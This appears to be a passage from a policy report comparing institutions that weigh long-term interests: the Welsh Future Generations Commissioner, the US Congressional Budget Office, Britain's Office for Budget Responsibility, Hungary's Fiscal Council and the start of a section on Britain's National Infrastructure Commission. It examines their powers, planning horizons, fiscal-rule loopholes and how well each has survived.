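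According to Walker's office, 50 public bodies responded to the 50 recommendations in the Future Generations Commissioner's 2025 report, and they have so far adopted 22 percent of the recommendations and accepted another 30 percent. The office also reports that all 13 public services boards are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with only half before the report. This is the most persuasive example of the office's influence, since the number doubled in little more than a year, but the boards may have had other reasons, and an assessment does not itself provide flood defences.

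### Should the commissioner be able to go to court?

The deputy commissioner, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, described three types of commissioner to the Senedd committee. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, sets legal standards and checks that bodies meet them. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, protects the rights of one group. A promoter encourages and advises. The future generations commissioner is a promoter, which Walker called the weakest type.

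Critics told the committee that the Act "lacks teeth". No one has successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision, and attempts to block fast-food outlets under it have failed. The Welsh Local Government Association added that the Act sets out no consequences for a policy that does nothing to advance the goals. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, accepted that advice was important while public bodies were getting used to their duties, but argued that this period has ended.

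Defenders of the present system replied that public bodies cooperate with a commissioner who coaches them, and that the threat of legal action would turn cooperation into box-ticking. Howe, Crompton and Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, broadly took this view. Two researchers cited Israel's commission as a warning against strong powers.

Some of the defenders, such as health organisations and the Vale of Glamorgan council, were bodies that a stronger commissioner could take to court. Self-interest may not explain their view, since Denbighshire council and the Pembrokeshire Coast National Park Authority are also bound by the Act and were among its critics.

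Witnesses reported plenty of box-ticking under the current system, which weakens the box-ticking argument. The Institute of Welsh Affairs calls this "future-generations washing", which means using the Act's language while working against its aims. But a right to sue might not achieve much. The legal scholar Caer Smyth told the committee that courts could probably already review some of the Act's duties, such as the duty to take account of long-term needs, but that these concern how a body makes a decision, not what it decides. A council that considered the next 25 years and still chose the cheap option might well win in court.

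Howe proposed a narrow power to ask a court to step in when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. The committee went further, recommending that the government consider letting the commissioner bring a case whenever a decision goes against the Act's principles and goals. Howe's version looks more workable because a judge can decide whether a health board ignored a recommendation without giving a reason, but would struggle to decide whether a new road goes against "a prosperous Wales".

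The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Jenny Rathbone, calling for "real teeth". The committee's report is more cautious, and warns that too much enforcement could damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies.

### Who pays for a review

By March 2026 commissioners had used their section 20 review power only twice, both times under Howe. The Institute of Welsh Affairs told the Senedd committee that such reviews take a lot of resources and that it is unclear whether they changed anything. Howe replied that threatening a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act.

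Reviews are rare partly because of money. The office used to build up reserves for years when it planned a review, but a change in accounting rules ended that. It now depends on ministers for the extra money, though they are among the people it may want to investigate. The committee called this unacceptable and wanted a solution before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026.

It recommended that, in the longer term, the government consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, with the law in place by early 2029 so that it covers the next appointment. Parliamentary funding did not protect Israel's commissioner, but that commissioner was delaying the work of the parliament that funded the office. The Welsh commissioner mainly reviews ministers, councils and health boards, so moving the budget to the Senedd would separate the office's funder from most of those it reviews. This change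 would probably do more for the office's independence than a right to sue.

### A new government, energy and data centres

After the election in May 2026, Rhun ap Iorwerth, the leader of Plaid Cymru, became First Minister. Walker welcomed the new government with an article, *A Warning from the Future* (2026), urging it to think 100 years ahead instead of 100 days. Plaid Cymru had promised to review the Act and work with the commissioner so that the Act delivers "meaningful, measurable change". Hutt had told the committee that the previous government saw no need for further change on enforcement, so Plaid Cymru's position is more open. But its promise includes nothing about court action or Senedd funding, and a review could weaken the Act. Walker asked the new ministers for an updated response to the 2025 recommendations by 1 November.

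In *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, also proposed a Committee for the Future that would examine all bills for their long-term effects, possibly with the commissioner as its main adviser. Finland's parliament has had a similar committee since 1993. The plan would involve the commissioner more closely in legislation but give the office no power to delay it, since elected members would decide what to do with the advice.

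In July Walker announced a section 20 review, the first since Howe left. It will examine how ministers and public bodies plan energy policy and infrastructure, and how communities could gain more from renewable energy (Business News Wales, *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*, 2026). Walker called it Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy, and planned to gather views from the public and experts in July and August before announcing the focus of the formal review in October. The review will be a useful test of the power because ministers will have to follow its recommendations, choose an alternative or have a good reason to refuse.

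Walker has publicly disagreed with the new government. In October, before an announcement about the M4 motorway, the commissioner urged it not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). A larger dispute began in November, when Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres. Walker wants national guidance and safeguards in place first, and planning decisions that are consistent with the Act (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). The countryside charity CPRW backed the pause until the data centres' combined environmental impact is assessed (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

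There is a large financial incentive to build data centres. The UK government expects its South Wales zone for AI development to bring £10 billion of investment and at least 5,000 jobs, some of them temporary, according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*. A Scottish countryside charity has questioned whether such job estimates are accurate. At UK level, Labour's Andy Burnham had already rejected a moratorium in September, calling data centres a potential "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

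Welsh ministers can ignore Walker's call, because the duty to follow or explain covers only recommendations from a section 20 review. But data centres use a lot of electricity, so Walker could probably make the same request through Project Ynni, and ministers would then have to give a reason for rejecting it.

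## The US Congressional Budget Office: projections over 10, 30 and 75 years

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost and projects the federal budget. It cannot compel anyone to act on the results, but the US Congress has written budget estimates into its own voting rules, so the estimated cost of a tax bill can decide whether it needs 51 votes in the Senate or 60. Congress created CBO in 1974 to stop depending on the president's budget staff for figures, and the office has survived every change of majority since.

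### Three horizons

CBO uses a different planning horizon for each of its main projections:

| Projection | Years ahead | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | Measuring the cost of bills |
| Long-term outlook | 30 | Showing where federal debt is heading |
| Social Security projections | 75 | Showing whether the programme's income will cover its benefits |

CBO revises all of these projections roughly once a year. The baseline shows what would happen to the budget if current laws did not change, and CBO does not offer it as a prediction. If the law says that a tax cut ends in a certain year, CBO generally assumes that it will. A bill's cost is the difference it would make to the baseline.

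The 10-year window is a convention that grew out of political fights. Steuerle (1999), in *Are Estimates for Years to Come Merely Science Fiction*, writes that official estimates once covered only the next year's budget, and that budget battles from the mid-1970s stretched them to three, five and then ten years. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits, notes in *Budget Process Reform* that most enforcement of budget rules stops within ten years.

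Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, needs longer projections. Someone who starts work at 20 may still be drawing a pension at 90, and legislators usually phase in benefit cuts so slowly that a 10-year estimate would miss most of the savings.

### From 75 years to 25, then 30

CBO's first full long-term report appeared in 1997, according to *How to Think About the U.S. Budget Challenge* by the economist Henry Aaron. The outlook was eventually extended to 75 years, and its projections for the later decades depended almost entirely on CBO's assumptions. A Brookings Institution summary reproduces six CBO projections from 2005, which combined different assumptions about taxes and spending. They ranged from a government debt of 449 percent of a year's economic output (GDP) by 2050 to a surplus of 124 percent.

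CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2010) concentrated on the next 25 years because projections become more uncertain the further they extend. It moved the projections through 2080 to an appendix rather than dropping them, because many people still wanted them. Aaron (2014), in *The Economics and Politics of Long-term Budget Projections*, welcomed the change and thought 75-year projections were useful for Social Security but not for Medicare, the health programme for older people, because Medicare's costs depend on medical technology that nobody can predict.

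CBO then lengthened the horizon again, from 25 years to 30, in *The 2016 Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2016). It had chosen 25 years because of forecast error, but CBO said it moved to 30 because Congress had shown interest in that period in its budget resolution.

### Tax cuts that expire on paper

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget bills can avoid this through reconciliation, which limits debate to 20 hours so a simple majority can pass them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) explains how the Senate tried to prevent abuse of this shortcut. In 1985, the Senate voted 96–0 for the Byrd rule, which keeps unrelated matter out of these bills. One part of the rule bars provisions that would increase the deficit in any year beyond the period the bill covers. Any senator can object to such a provision, and if the chair agrees,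 the Senate removes it unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule.

The Byrd rule itself was originally due to expire in January 1987, but Congress extended it twice and made it permanent in 1990. By 2022, senators had raised 83 objections under the rule, and 73 had succeeded at least partly.

The ban on later deficits was supposed to protect future budgets, but it also gave supporters of tax cuts a reason to write them with an end date. The large 2001 tax cuts included a clause ending them within ten years, and the 2003 cuts had sunset clauses too. Some senators argued in 2001 that reconciliation should allow permanent tax changes. Others said it was useful to re-examine such a big decision once economic conditions had changed.

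In practice, the end dates mostly distorted the projections. CBO had to assume that the tax cuts would expire, although its 2010 outlook acknowledged that Congress was widely expected to change the law. Under that assumption, debt would reach about 80 percent of GDP in 2035, compared with 185 percent if Congress extended most of the cuts and changed several other policies. Congress made most of the cuts permanent in early 2013. The Peterson Foundation, which also campaigns on the national debt, noted that projected debt under current law was then about twice what CBO had projected a year before, an increase that didn't require any change in the economy.

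### Two prices for one law

Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were also temporary, due to expire after 2025. Extending them would have been expensive by CBO's usual method, so Senate Republicans measured their 2025 bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, against a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the expiring cuts would continue anyway.

CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, gave the results for the bill's tax section under both methods. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reported CBO's final estimates for the whole law.

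| | Current law | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tax section, 2025–2034 | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits | Cuts deficits by $0.3 trillion |
| Does the tax section add to deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |
| Whole law as passed | Adds $3.4 trillion | Cuts deficits by $366 billion |

The second row mattered most for the Byrd rule. Permanent tax cuts would have broken the rule's ban on later deficits if measured against current law, but they complied when measured against current policy. CBO could not decide which baseline applied, because the Senate Budget Committee determines which figures count when the Senate enforces the rule, and the committee's chairman had chosen current policy as the new baseline.

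There is a reasonable case for a current-policy baseline. CBO's usual method already assumes that some spending programmes will continue after their legal authority lapses, so treating expiring tax cuts differently is a little arbitrary. A projection that includes tax rises nobody expects is also not much use as a warning. The problem arises when Congress measures a tax cut against current law to pass it, then against current policy to renew it.

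Suppose a tax cut costs 100 a year and expires after eight years, so it costs 800 over a 10-year window. Congress then makes it permanent just before it expires. The extension costs 1,000 over the next ten years when measured against current law, but nothing when measured against current policy. If the official estimate uses current policy, the two estimates together will have counted only 800 of the 1,800 that the tax cut costs over 18 years.

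The 2025 law contains new temporary provisions, so the same thing could happen again. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that making ten of them permanent would add $858 billion to deficits. Auerbach and Gale (2026) calculate in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* that debt would reach 211 percent of GDP in 2056 if Congress extended the temporary tax cuts and maintained government services, compared with 175 percent under current law.

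The pay-as-you-go law, another safeguard, also failed. It requires automatic spending cuts when new laws add to the deficit. The size of the cuts depends on the average yearly increase over 5 or 10 years, whichever is larger (CBO, 2025). But a funding law set the running totals to zero for all years (White House, 2026), so no cuts followed.

### The 75-year balance

CBO makes its own Social Security projections, but the best-known ones come from the programme's trustees, most of whom are members of the president's cabinet. Their main long-term measure is the actuarial balance:

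actuarial balance = (income + existing reserves − costs) / taxable payroll

Taxable payroll is all earnings subject to Social Security tax. The trustees add up the present value of each item over 75 years, and they count a reserve of one year's costs at the end of the period as a cost. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, gives the latest balance as −4.42 percent. If Congress immediately raised the payroll tax by 4.42 percentage points, split between workers and employers, the programme could pay full benefits until 2100.

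This balance gets worse even when every forecast is right. For example, if a programme runs deficits of 1, 2 and 3 percent of payroll over a three-year window, the average without discounting is 2 percent. A year later, the window drops the first year and adds a new one with a deficit of 4 percent, so the average rises to 3 percent. In 2026, moving the actual 75-year window forward by a year added 0.07 percentage points to the 75-year deficit. Since 1983, these shifts have added 2.51 points, more than half of the total deterioration.

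Munnell points out that, because the 75-year window moves forward each year, a reform that exactly closed the gap would show a new deficit the following year. The yearly change is therefore a poor guide to whether the programme's prospects have worsened. In 2026 the deficit grew by 0.60 points, and lower expected birth rates contributed far more to the increase than the moving window did.

The same measure helped shape the programme's most important reform. In 1983 Social Security was close to running out of money, and Congress passed a package that left it with a projected 75-year surplus of 0.02 percent of payroll. One of the changes raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67. The increase applies in full only to people born in 1960 or after, and it began about 20 years after the package passed, so a 10-year estimate would have shown no savings from it.

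The 75-year horizon seems to have improved the design of the 1983 reform, but Congress probably acted because the reserves were about to run out. In 1984 the trustees expected the pension fund to last another 68 years. They now expect it to run out in 2032, when it could pay only 78 percent of benefits. They have reported the approaching shortfall year after year, but Congress has not passed another reform on the scale of the 1983 one.

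### Should the window ever end?

The trustees also estimate the shortfall over an infinite horizon. This removes the moving-window problem because it includes costs from year 76 onward. It also shows whether a reform has only postponed a deficit.

Much of an infinite-horizon total comes from years about which nobody knows anything. If the yearly deficit stays at a constant share of payroll, the part of the total that falls after year 75 depends on how far the discount rate exceeds payroll growth. If the gap is 2 percentage points, about 23 percent of the total falls after year 75, and if it is 1 point, about 47 percent does. With no gap, the total is infinite. Aaron objects that such projections hold their year-75 assumptions constant forever, so they add no new information.

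That objection looks right for forecasting, but an infinite sum can still show that a reform merely moves costs past the window. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) has a simpler test for this. "Sustainable solvency" requires reserves to stay positive for all 75 years and to be stable or rising, relative to yearly costs, at the end. A reform that leaves the programme deteriorating in year 75 fails this test, which doesn't require estimates for the year 2300.

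Seventy-five years may be too long a horizon even for Social Security forecasts, in which Aaron has confidence. This year the trustees lowered the number of children they assume women will eventually have, on average, from 1.90 to 1.75, but the current rate is 1.59. Depending on the trustees' assumptions, retirement and survivors' benefits would cost between 12 and 30 percent of payroll in 2100.

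### How accurate are the projections?

CBO's older debt projections look too optimistic now:

| Published | Projection | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Debt of 40.5 to 43.5 percent of GDP in 2010 | About 62 percent in 2010 |
| 2013 | Debt reaches 100 percent in 2038 | 101 percent in 2026 |
| 2016 | Debt of 86 percent in 2026 | 101 percent in 2026 |

The first row is the most striking because it covers only five years. The six projections from 2005 ranged widely for 2050 but barely differed for 2010, and all of them missed the 2010 figure by at least 18 points because a financial crisis intervened. The 2013 figure comes from CBO's *The 2013 Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2013), and the 2026 figure from CBO's February baseline (2026). It would be unfair to count the whole gap between them as forecast error, since CBO's projections deliberately assume that laws will not change, and Congress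 later cut taxes and spent heavily during the pandemic.

Projections for 30 years ahead change even more. In 2016, CBO lowered its figure for 2046 by 14 percentage points within six months, mainly because it expected lower interest rates. *The 2020 Long-Term Budget Outlook* (CBO, 2020) raised the 2049 figure by 45 points in one year, largely because of the pandemic. CBO (2022) then lowered the 2051 figure by 22 points.

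In its last three outlooks, CBO projected that debt in 30 years would be 166 percent of GDP (2024 outlook), 156 percent (2025) and 175 percent (2026). The final years differ, but the projection for 2055 alone rose from 156 to 172 percent between the 2025 and 2026 outlooks, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*. CRFB attributes most of the increase to the 2025 tax law and higher interest rates. CBO finished the 2026 figures before the Supreme Court struck down some of the new tariffs, and it had expected higher tariffs to reduce deficits by $3 trillion over ten years.

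The difference between 156 and 175 is therefore too uncertain to base a decision on, but the direction is much more reliable. In 2016, when debt was 75 percent of GDP, CBO varied four of its main assumptions together and projected debt of between 93 and 196 percent for 2046, an increase even at the low end.

Economists disagree about how to respond to this uncertainty. CRFB's *Discussing the Uncertainty of Long-Term Budget Projections* describes a debate in which Alan Auerbach argued that governments, like households, should save more because things could turn out worse than expected. Aaron's paper makes the political point that acting early can rule out a better option later. David Kamin, a legal scholar, suggested triggers, such as taxes and benefits that adjust automatically to keep Social Security solvent. This approach relies least on forecasts, although Congress could switch off a trigger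 as easily as it reset the pay-as-you-go totals.

AI makes the later years harder to project. CBO's February baseline assumes that productivity will grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI, but its projection of economic growth in later years is much the same as the one it made a year earlier. Munnell reports that CBO expects productivity to grow by 1.3 percent a year over the next decade. The trustees expect about 1.6 percent, even though they concluded that it was too early to know what effect AI would have.

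CBO based its forecast on economic developments up to 3 December 2025, so it does not account for AI's very rapid progress over the following year. If the economy grew by half a percentage point a year more than CBO expects, it would be about 16 percent larger after 30 years. Even with no change in tax revenue or interest rates, this would reduce debt in 2056 from 175 to about 151 percent of GDP. CBO can correct such an error gradually in its yearly reviews, but Congress may have passed permanent laws in the meantime.

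### Why it has lasted

CBO is useful even to people who dislike its conclusions. In 2025 it produced 779 cost estimates and 102 reports and other analyses, and received thousands of requests for technical help (CBO, 2026). Without it, members of Congress would have to rely on the president's staff or lobbyists for estimates of what their own bills would cost. Members often want a CBO estimate so that their bill can move forward, whereas Israel's commissioner for future generations could only slow bills down.

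CBO also serves both parties. In 2025 it estimated the cost of the tax bill using the Republican chairman's method, then answered the Democrats' questions using the ordinary baseline. After a later hearing, eight House Republicans sent written questions to CBO's director, Phillip Swagel. One of them, Buddy Carter, asked CBO to prioritize a bill on cancer treatments, and CBO (2026) replied that it expected to provide a range of estimates by late spring.

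CBO sets out options without recommending any. This protects it from the charge of mixing facts with moral judgments, which an Israeli legislator accused the commissioner of doing. It also limits what CBO can achieve, since it has reported rising debt for decades and debt has kept rising.

CBO's critics mostly attack its accuracy. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that the president's economic advisers expected the 2025 law, together with the rest of his programme, to reduce deficits by $8.87 trillion. That figure does not directly contradict CBO's estimate, because it includes those other policies and uses the current-policy baseline. The outlet also accused CBO of notable errors on earlier laws. The Washington Stand's *Merkley Flaunts New CBO Letter Saying OBBB Will Hike Deficit* (2025) quoted critics who dismissed CBO's estimate as more of the same.

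The choice of baseline did more damage than these complaints. Senate leaders could ask CBO for a second estimate and use that one, so they did not need to abolish the office or dismiss its director. CBO's durability may depend partly on how easily Congress can bypass it. But CBO published both estimates, so anyone could see how much the change of method altered the result.

The rules for appointing the director also help. The leaders of the two chambers choose the director for a four-year term, and either chamber can remove the director by a simple vote. This gives the director little formal protection, but when a term ends, as the current one does on 3 January 2027, the law lets the director stay until the leaders appoint a successor. Congress therefore cannot leave the office without a head just by doing nothing, which is how Israel's commission ended.

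## Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility: 50-year projections and short-term targets

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) does much the same work as CBO, except that its forecasts are also the government's official ones. It makes projections up to 50 years ahead, but the targets ministers must meet are only three years away, and the target year has started to move forward.

Chancellor George Osborne set up the office in 2010. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave it a legal duty to "examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances" and "complete discretion" in how it does so, although it must base its work on the government's actual policies, not on alternatives. A committee of three people runs the office. The Treasury needs the consent of the Treasury Committee, the MPs who oversee the finance ministry, to appoint or dismiss any of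 the three, according to the committee's report *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). Among the office's equivalents abroad, only the Belgian and Dutch ones also produce their governments' official budget forecasts.

### Why 50 years?

The 2011 Act doesn't set a time horizon for the office's projections. Before the office existed, the Treasury looked up to 50 years ahead in long-term reports, such as one held by the UK Parliament, and chose to concentrate on demographic change. Ageing is slow and fairly predictable, since anyone who will be 68 or older in 2075 is already an adult. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until 2025, argued in AOL's *Britain's choice* that demographic pressures emerge over 50 years and matter much more than any one government's starting position.

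Public Finance's *OBR report* raised an obvious objection to 50-year projections by asking readers to imagine one published in 1961 for the years to 2011. Forecasters in 1961 might have got the number of pensioners roughly right, but they would have had no reason to expect the oil shocks of the 1970s or the financial crisis of 2008.

The OBR accepts much of this. OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) describes its projections as scenarios, not forecasts, because a government would almost certainly act before debt got so high. Its baseline assumes that current policies continue:

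| Percent of GDP | 2030–31 | 2075–76 |
|---|---|---|
| Health spending | 8 | 13 |
| State pensions | 5 | 9 |
| All spending except debt interest | 40 | 49 |
| Revenue except interest | 41 | 41 |
| Government debt | 95 | 300 |

The debt figure was 274 percent in the previous full projection, published in 2024, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026). Debt projections are very sensitive to productivity. If one measure of productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year instead of 1.0, debt in 2075–76 would be about 120 percentage points lower. But that assumes governments would save the extra revenue. If they kept spending constant as a share of the economy, as they broadly have for the past 50 years, most of the improvement would disappear.

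The projections are more useful for showing how delay increases the spending cuts or tax rises needed, which a five-year forecast cannot show. To keep debt at 95 percent of GDP in the 2070s, the government could permanently cut spending or raise taxes by 3.8 percent of GDP in 2031–32. If it waited until the early 2050s, it would need a change of 8 percent of GDP.

The Treasury must respond to these reports, and one recent decision suggests that it takes them into account. The OBR had repeatedly warned about the "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. Pensions therefore rise faster than wages when earnings growth is weak, and don't fall back relative to wages when it recovers. The government now plans to let them fall back, and the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget,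 estimates that this could lower debt by about 25 percent of GDP in 2075–76. The change doesn't start until April 2030, after the next general election, and the government also intends to expand social care, which could use up some of the savings.

The 50-year baseline also depends on promises about the next five years. It assumes that the government will turn a deficit of 1.4 percent of GDP, excluding debt interest, into a surplus of 1.5 percent by 2030–31, the largest since 2000–01. If the deficit stays at 1.4 percent, debt begins its unsustainable rise in the early 2030s instead of the 2040s. Recent governments have repeatedly postponed such improvements, and the way they set their targets makes postponement easy.

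### How to meet a target without reaching it

Suppose a rule requires a balanced budget by the last year of a five-year forecast. The government runs a deficit of 4 every year. It plans a fuel tax rise that would bring in 5 a year from next year, but each year it postpones the rise by another year.

| Forecast made in | Target year | Forecast for the target year | Actual result in the year of the forecast |
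|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 | Surplus of 1 | Deficit of 4 |
| 2027 | 2032 | Surplus of 1 | Deficit of 4 |
| 2028 | 2033 | Surplus of 1 | Deficit of 4 |
| 2031 | 2036 | Surplus of 1 | Deficit of 4 |

The government meets the rule every year without ever balancing its budget, because the target year keeps moving forward. In 2031, the rule applies to 2036. Each forecast shows a surplus instead of a deficit only because it includes a planned tax rise, which never takes effect.

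British governments have treated fuel duty much like this since 2010. Officially, the duty rises with inflation, but chancellors keep freezing it, and in 2022 they added a supposedly temporary cut of 5p a litre that is still in force. The October 2026 Budget postponed the increase again, until July 2027. The OBR puts the total cost of the freezes and the cut at £139 billion. It still has to include the planned increases in its forecast because they are stated government policy. They account for £4.3 billion of the £14.5 billion margin by which the government currently expects to meet its main target.

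That target concerns the current budget, which is revenue minus day-to-day spending and leaves out investment. The rule the government set in October 2024 required a surplus in 2029–30. That date stayed fixed until October 2026, when 2029–30 became the third year of the forecast. The target year will now move forward with the forecast. A second target, for debt to fall as a share of GDP, has the same timetable.

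The forecast return to surplus moved later even while the target year was fixed. In October 2024 and March 2025, the OBR forecast that the current budget would reach surplus in 2027–28. In November 2025 it forecast 2028–29, and it now forecasts 2029–30, the target year. The OBR gives the government a 56 percent chance of meeting the target. Ministers would need to plan for a surplus of about £50 billion to have a 70 percent chance.

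According to *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025), Care England's note of a House of Lords hearing, the economist Ben Zaranko said that fixed target dates make a promise more credible but leave less room to respond to a crisis. A fixed target set five years earlier could force a government to cut spending in the middle of a recession. Zaranko thought a three-year rolling target was a reasonable balance, but warned that rolling targets let governments promise implausible savings later.

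The Lords committee was more critical, finding that ministers can meet the debt target with promises "which are never fulfilled" (quoted in Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, 2026). IFA Magazine's *Governments must stop using fiscal ‘headroom’ as a piggy bank they can* reports that the committee proposes a further commitment that debt should be lower in the third year than in the first. This would stop a government from letting debt rise for two years and then promising a tiny fall. But both figures would still be forecasts, and the government would already pass because the OBR expects debt, on the government's preferred measure, to fall from 83.8 percent of GDP in the first year to 83.1 percent in the third.

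Shortening the horizon to three years probably helps more. From the next spending review, ministers will have to set detailed departmental budgets for the target year, which will make it harder to rely on unspecified cuts. But the shorter horizon does not address planned tax rises that governments repeatedly cancel, such as those in fuel duty. A simple remedy would be to publish the margin with and without such rises, as the OBR already does for fuel duty, and to apply the rule to the lower figure.

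### The 2022 mini-budget and the fiscal lock

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without an OBR forecast. The office had offered to prepare one, but the law did not require one because this "mini-budget" was not formally a Budget.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Interest rates on long-term government debt rose so quickly that the Bank of England bought bonds to stop a crisis in pension funds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng three weeks after the announcement. His successor cancelled most of the tax cuts, and Truss resigned soon afterwards.

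It is unclear how much the missing OBR forecast contributed to the fall in bond prices. The tax cuts were large and the government had not said how it would pay for them, interest rates were already rising in many countries, and some pension funds had investments that forced them to sell bonds as prices fell. A forecast would have shown investors how much the government needed to borrow, which might have alarmed them anyway. Still, bypassing the office gave them a reason to suspect that the figures were bad. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that independent budget watchdogs reduce governments' borrowing costs, so a chancellor has a financial reason to keep one. The Future Governance Forum's *Do the UK's fiscal rules need to change?* calls for reforming the rules, but it also treats Truss as a warning against weakening the institutions.

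Labour closed the legal gap after it won the 2024 election. Under the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a report before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR can produce the report anyway. The Treasury's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility text on the fiscal lock* (2024) describes this as protection against decisions big enough to threaten economic stability. Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out in* gives the threshold as 1 percent of GDP in any financial year, or roughly £30 billion, so the rule would have applied to the mini-budget. RegFollower notes an exception for emergency measures that will end within two years.

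Under what the government calls the "fiscal lock", a chancellor can still announce an unaffordable tax cut but can no longer prevent the OBR from publishing its cost. The OBR cannot block or delay the measure. The threshold that triggers the lock is set in the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Treasury writes and governments have revised several times, so it would be easier to raise than if it were set in the Act.

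### An early release and an empty chair

Relations between the office and ministers were already tense before the November 2025 Budget. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, complained that the OBR was "choosing this moment" to lower its productivity forecast, according to City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy*. On 26 November, the office accidentally published its forecast online before Reeves had announced the Budget. Brusnahan (2025), in *Budget 25*, called this an "unprecedented leak". Hughes resigned on 1 December. In Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025), a minister told MPs that the government would carry out the forensic check of earlier releases that the OBR had recommended.

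The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor. The two remaining members led the office jointly and signed the 50-year projections of July 2026 on their own. MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel as chair that month. Their veto protects the office against an unsuitable candidate, but they cannot fill a post if the Treasury nominates nobody. Israel's commission ended when nobody filled its vacant post, but the OBR could keep working because the law gives its powers to a committee instead of one person.

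Ministers have since changed how the office works, but they have not reduced its independence much. The OBR lists a 2026 amendment under which it formally assesses the government's main target once a year. It still publishes two forecasts, so the main effect is that a slightly worse spring forecast no longer pressures ministers to find savings within weeks. Reeves had proposed something similar before the early release. For the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury also asked to see only one forecast before choosing its policies, instead of the several drafts it used to receive. This should make it harder to adjust a policy repeatedly until the forecast just meets the target, a practice that witnesses at the Lords hearing had complained about.

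The Treasury Committee's MPs mostly sided with the office and warned policymakers to stop using it as a scapegoat (Investment Week, *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat for difficult fiscal*, 2026).

### Why Hungary's Fiscal Council did not survive

Hungary's parliament passed a law creating a Fiscal Council in late 2008, shortly after the country needed a rescue loan from the International Monetary Fund and the European Union. The council had three members with nine-year terms and its own professional staff. In autumn 2010 it criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government. By the end of the year, parliament had taken away its staff and almost all its budget.

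The council that replaced it consists of the central bank governor, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair chosen by Hungary's president. It is formally stronger than the OBR, because parliament cannot pass a budget without its consent. But it has had little capacity to produce its own forecasts, so it has to rely on the government's figures, which makes its veto of little use.

Legal protection does not explain why the OBR survived. The Treasury funds it, and an ordinary majority in Parliament could abolish it. MPs must approve a dismissal, but that rule would not have stopped what happened in Hungary, where the government did not need to dismiss the members one by one.

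Market pressure is a better explanation, especially for 2022, but it did not save Hungary's council, even though Hungary also depended on investors and had asked for a rescue only two years earlier. Perhaps the council was too new for investors to miss it, whereas the OBR had produced forecasts for 12 years before Truss's government bypassed it.

The routine need for forecasts probably made the biggest difference. If Parliament abolished the OBR, the Treasury would have to rebuild its own forecasting team before the next Budget. Hungary's finance ministry had never stopped making forecasts, so closing the council's office did not interrupt them. CBO benefits from similar dependence. Such dependence can't be essential, however, because most countries with independent budget watchdogs get their official forecasts from somewhere else.

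Orbán's government was weakening many institutions at once, whereas Truss's ignored the OBR for one announcement and did not try to close it. No British government has tried to do what Hungary's did, so the office's record since 2010 is little evidence of whether it could survive such an attempt.

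## Britain's National Infrastructure Commission: a 30-year view that lasted ten years

In October 2015 George Osborne, the chancellor who had set up the OBR, announced a second independent adviser, the National Infrastructure Commission. Its job was to work out which railways, power lines, reservoirs and flood defences Britain would need over the next 30 years. Parliament put the OBR into law within a year of its creation but never did the same for the commission, which stopped operating on 1 April 2025 after publishing two assessments.

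### Stop-start investment

Large projects usually outlast the ministers who approve them, and each new minister can reopen earlier decisions. In HM Treasury's consultation paper *National Infrastructure Commission* (2016), ministers blamed a "fragile and incomplete political and public consensus" for changes of direction and stop-start investment. A review led by the engineer John Armitt had already called for a national strategy covering 25 to 30 years. The commission's first consultation, *The National Infrastructure Assessment* (2016), added that departments planned separately. Electric transport and heating, for example, could more than double demand on the power sector, so transport planners could create a shortage that energy planners had not prepared for.

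Once in every parliament, the commission assessed the country's needs in transport, energy, water, waste, flood defence and digital networks. Housing, schools and hospitals were outside its remit. It also carried out narrower studies that ministers requested, and reported each year on whether the government was doing what it had agreed to. The UK Government's *Charter for the National Infrastructure Commission* required ministers to respond to every recommendation, normally within six months and never later than a year, and to give reasons when they disagreed.

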